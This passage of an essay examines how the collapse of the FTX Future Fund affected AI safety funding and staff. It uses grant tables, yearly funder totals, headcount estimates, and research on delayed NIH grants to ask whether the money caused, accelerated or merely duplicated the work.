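| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | None tied to the grant |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (two grants) | $520,000 | None tied to the grants |
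| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Probably won an Inverse Scaling Prize |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers | $380,000 | Helped choose Survival and Flourishing Fund grants in 2023 |
| Brian Christian | $300,000 | None tied to the grant |
| Daniel Brown, University of Utah | $280,000 | $31,773 from Open Philanthropy in 2023, for a course |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | $272,000 | None tied to the grant |
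| AI Impacts | $250,000 | $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 |
| Peter Hrosso | $230,000 | None tied to the grant |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | None tied to the grant |

Of the organisations, AI Impacts, whose grant was for repeating a survey of AI experts, has the clearest record of survival, with about three staff still there in 2025. A professor like Levine or Häggström would have kept working either way, so his activity in 2023 doesn't show whether the project went ahead. If several of these projects had quietly stopped, the public record would look much as it does now.

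The list may also be missing a larger grant. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), one person's dataset of 323 events in the field, records $6.6 million from FTX to Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, in July 2022, which would be more than Ought received. No other source seems to confirm the grant. If the record is right, FTX provided roughly a third of Redwood's grants that year, and Redwood would be another well-connected survivor. Coefficient Giving has since granted Redwood more than $70 million over two years, according to Manifund.

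### What the field had to spend

Nobody keeps official accounts for AI safety, so a yearly total means adding up the main funders.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $35M | $46M | $40M, technical work only |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7M | $30M | $41M, all causes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $6M | $4M | $4M |
| Future Fund | $32M | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $80M | $80M | At least $85M |

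The 2023 figures and the Future Fund's $32 million come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy's 2022 figure adds Ajeya Cotra's estimate of $25 million for technical work to the $10.3 million that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives for governance. The same approach gives $43 million for 2023, close enough to $46 million to suggest that the method works. Two of the three Long-Term Future Fund figures assume that two-thirds of the fund's grants went to AI, the share McAleese estimated for 2023.

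On these numbers the Future Fund provided about 40% of the money in 2022, which is probably near the top of the plausible range. Its staff had counted only $20 million for AI by June, and using that figure would make the share 29%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly $18 million across all causes in 2022, and if nearly all of that went to AI, the Future Fund's share falls from 40% to about 35%. Counting instead the $32 million a year that McAleese thinks AI companies spent on their own safety teams would lower it from 40% to 29%.

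Excluding the Future Fund's grants, the field received about $48 million in 2022. The other three funders gave $32 million more in 2023, the same amount the Future Fund had given. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accounted for most of the increase, giving $23 million more. Open Philanthropy gave $11 million more, probably mostly for governance, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave slightly less. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 figure should be nearer $18 million, the field's total fell by about an eighth instead of staying level.

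Funding in 2021, the year before the Future Fund existed, is harder to estimate. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's technical grants that year at $81.7 million, but Cotra recalls that $25 million was well above earlier years. The larger figure probably includes other kinds of AI work and counts long grants in full, such as $11 million over five years for a Berkeley research centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, also received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor in 2021. Counted by date of award, funding may have been higher in 2021 than in 2022, even with FTX's grants included in the 2022 total.

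The yearly totals don't show when the money arrived or who received it. Much of the 2023 money came in April or later, too late for somebody whose salary had stopped at Christmas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave mainly to organisations, and its average AI safety grant was $274,000, nearly three times the average for the Future Fund's AI regrants excluding Ought's.

Donors also seem to have protected AI funding at the expense of other causes. *Historical EA Funding Data* (2025) found that grants from effective altruist funders across all causes had been falling steadily since 2022, and that global health was losing out to AI and other long-term priorities.

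AI safety funding has grown far beyond its 2022 size. Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, and the amounts funders expect to give in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. $32 million would be less than 2% of the 2026 total, though both totals count some money twice and the 2026 total includes Coefficient Giving's whole budget for catastrophic risks.

### Staff and organisations

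The field's headcount also grew. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research. Its estimate for 2025 is about 1,100, including 600 on technical research and 500 on other work such as policy and advocacy.

In his 2022 estimate, made before FTX failed, he forecast 484 technical staff in 2025. He found 604, about a quarter more than the pre-collapse trend implied. But ChatGPT was also released in that period, and some of the gap may come from a more thorough search in the second count.

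McAleese's list of technical organisations also gives founding and closure dates. Fourteen of the organisations started in 2022, ten in 2023 and fifteen in 2024. The dip in 2023 is what one would expect if founders had trouble finding money that year, but a drop of four organisations could easily be chance. The list of policy and advocacy groups shows no dip.

Only three technical organisations on McAleese's list have a closure date, all in 2024. This is weak evidence that the FTX collapse closed few organisations, because the list omits Ought, which stopped its own research in 2023. McAleese found organisations by searching the web in 2025 and visiting their sites, a method that will tend to miss groups that had already closed. He also missed people at groups that still exist. One reader from a Berkeley centre thought it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed, though another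 reader thought the figure for his own institute was several times too high.

### Why the comparison isn't clean

Researchers usually study an event like this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group. Anything that helped both groups equally cancels out. If FTX grantees went from 10 papers a year to 12 while similar researchers went from 10 to 15, the estimated effect of the collapse would be (12 − 10) − (15 − 10) = −3 papers a year, even though the grantees published more than before.

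ChatGPT probably helped some cases more than others. It gave companies and governments a reason to want evaluations and policy advice, and it brought Elicit thousands of users. It did much less for a student working on alignment theory. Governance funding nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, according to the figures in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, while Cotra's technical grants barely changed.

The two groups also differed before November 2022. Regrantors looked for people whom other funders had missed, so many FTX grantees were new to the field, and newcomers drop out more often whatever happens to their funding. This would make the collapse look more harmful than it was. Open Philanthropy's pause and higher bar would make it look less harmful, because they hurt applicants who had never taken FTX money and so narrowed the gap between the groups.

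Funders gave replacement money to the projects they thought best, so a comparison of rescued and abandoned projects partly measures the funders' judgement. For example, Open Philanthropy turned down AI Safety Camp, which some reviewers already thought was getting weaker. The record cannot show whether a weak camp with $255,000 would have done better than a strong one without it.

Some failures were never written down. The best tool for finding them may be the database that Manifund described in *Announcing Trace*, which covers more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients since 2003. Someone could look up every Future Fund grantee and see who got money again. But the database wouldn't distinguish a person who took a job at an AI company from one who gave up on AI safety, since neither would have any later grants.

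A better comparison, which nobody has made, is between the grants approved in September and October 2022 that had been paid when FTX's payments abruptly stopped and those still waiting for paperwork. The same staff chose both sets, and both groups of grantees then experienced the release of ChatGPT and the same rush for replacement money. The match wouldn't be perfect, because university grants take longer to process than payments to individuals, but it would be much closer than comparing Ought with a first-year student. It would require the payment dates, which the estate presumably has.

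### What happens when health grants arrive late

The economist Wei Yang Tham has made almost this comparison for American health research. The National Institutes of Health funds many university labs through the R01, a four- or five-year grant that labs can apply to renew. Sometimes the agency approves a renewal but the money comes late, for instance because Congress hasn't passed a budget.

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 universities to compare labs whose renewed funding arrived more than 30 days late with labs whose funding arrived on time. All the labs had won renewal, so the study wasn't comparing good projects with rejected ones.

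At the lowest point, labs with only one such grant spent 96% less than uninterrupted labs, and they took about nine months after the old grant ran out to catch up. From three months before that date to a year after it, they spent about half as much in total as uninterrupted labs. Labs with several grants kept their spending steady. Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the interrupted labs published less. He also warned that the agency may pay its favourite labs first, which would make delays look more harmful to research output than they are.

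The follow-up, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), linked lab staff to tax and census records for 2005 to 2018. In labs with one grant, a funding delay raised the chance that a staff member would have no US job by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs, and there was no effect on faculty.

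About half of those who dropped out of US employment had left the country, and most published less afterwards. Those who stayed in work earned 20% less than peers whose funding was not interrupted. Staff in labs with several grants saw no change in jobs or pay. Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the harm happens early. One lab head described a technician who had already taken another job by the time the money came.

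The FTX cases fit this pattern. ARC behaved like a lab with several grants, and Kettnaker like a trainee in a lab with one. His loss was worse than any in these studies, where the late grants eventually arrived. A wealthy donor might also rescue an AI safety group faster than a university would cover a funding gap in a biology lab, and work on small models costs far less than running a biology lab.

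If the collapse had affected one junior person on each of the 76 AI grants made by June as much as a late grant affects a trainee, fewer than five extra people would have left. Even an effect five times as large would mean about 23 extra departures, in a field of 400 people whose technical side was growing by roughly a fifth each year. A loss of that size wouldn't be visible in any of the totals above.

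### The case that the grants caused the work

The collapse mostly tested whether existing projects survived, so the better evidence that the Future Fund's money caused the work is how projects started. The fund gave $95,000 to help create Apart Research, which had 30 staff by McAleese's 2025 count, about as many as METR. Most students in ML Safety Scholars said they wouldn't have taken the course without the stipend.

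Manifund, which has run its own regranting scheme since 2023, offers a similar example from after the collapse. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes an August 2023 grant of $143,000 that got Timaeus, an interpretability group, started. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund was raising money when it published this account and chose one of its successes, but the case illustrates how much can follow from a small first grant.

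Tham and colleagues' findings also support this view. If a funding delay of a month or two can push people out for years, replacement money that took five months to arrive came too late for some of them, however generous it was.

Other first funders existed, which weakens this argument. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about half of the applications it considered in full, so a promising founder whom the Future Fund turned down had a fair chance elsewhere. Whether Apart would exist without its $95,000 depends mostly on whether its founders would have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund next, and that isn't on record.

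### The case that the grants brought the work forward

Ought could have continued at its old size until mid-2024 without FTX. Researchers outside Anthropic arrived at sparse autoencoders at about the same time as Anthropic. ARC's evaluations team doesn't seem to have lost even a month of work. In each case, it's easy to imagine the same thing happening without FTX, only later or on a smaller scale.

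Across AI safety, the number of technical staff grew beyond the forecast made before the collapse. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 69 interpretability papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. Tham found that even labs that had only one grant were spending normally again within a year. The Future Fund's staff had thought that other funders would largely have funded their best grants anyway.

This argument relies heavily on survivors, though. Every example had savings or rich backers, or worked on a topic that several teams were already pursuing. Lighthaven lacked the last advantage, since nobody else seems to have been about to turn a run-down Berkeley hotel into a venue for AI safety conferences. ChatGPT also accounts for an unknown share of the growth in staff and papers, and it would have raised those numbers whether or not FTX's grants had caused the work.

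Doing research sooner can also be very valuable. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within ten years should value an extra year of research much more than someone who expects them in fifty, so two people could agree about what the grants did and still disagree about whether the field depended on them.

### The case that other funders insured it

The collapse may not have tested the field's dependence on money, because the lost money was soon replaced. Total funding in 2023 roughly matched the 2022 total. Open Philanthropy took over both contests and gave ARC exactly the amount ARC was returning. Tallinn's fund more than quadrupled its AI grants, measured against the lower estimate for 2022. Much of the field resembled the labs with several grants in Tham and colleagues' study, where one late payment had no measurable effect.

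This explains the good outcomes without assuming that the projects could have managed on their own. It also implies that projects the insurance didn't cover would struggle, and the few known cases fit. Kettnaker left his doctorate, and AI Safety Camp kept going only on unpaid work. Two cases aren't many, and the camp still grew that year, but neither project looks able to continue indefinitely without funding.

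Replacement funding was patchy and favoured groups that donors already knew. It also depended on donors having separate fortunes. In November 2022, Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes were independent enough that one donor could step in where the other didn't, as Tallinn did for Lightcone.

The funders are less separate now. Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and his wife mainly fund, provided about 72% of the 2025 giving that Manifund counted, and the next largest funder gave less than a sixth as much. In 2026 Moskovitz also became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second funder, and he is providing $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round.
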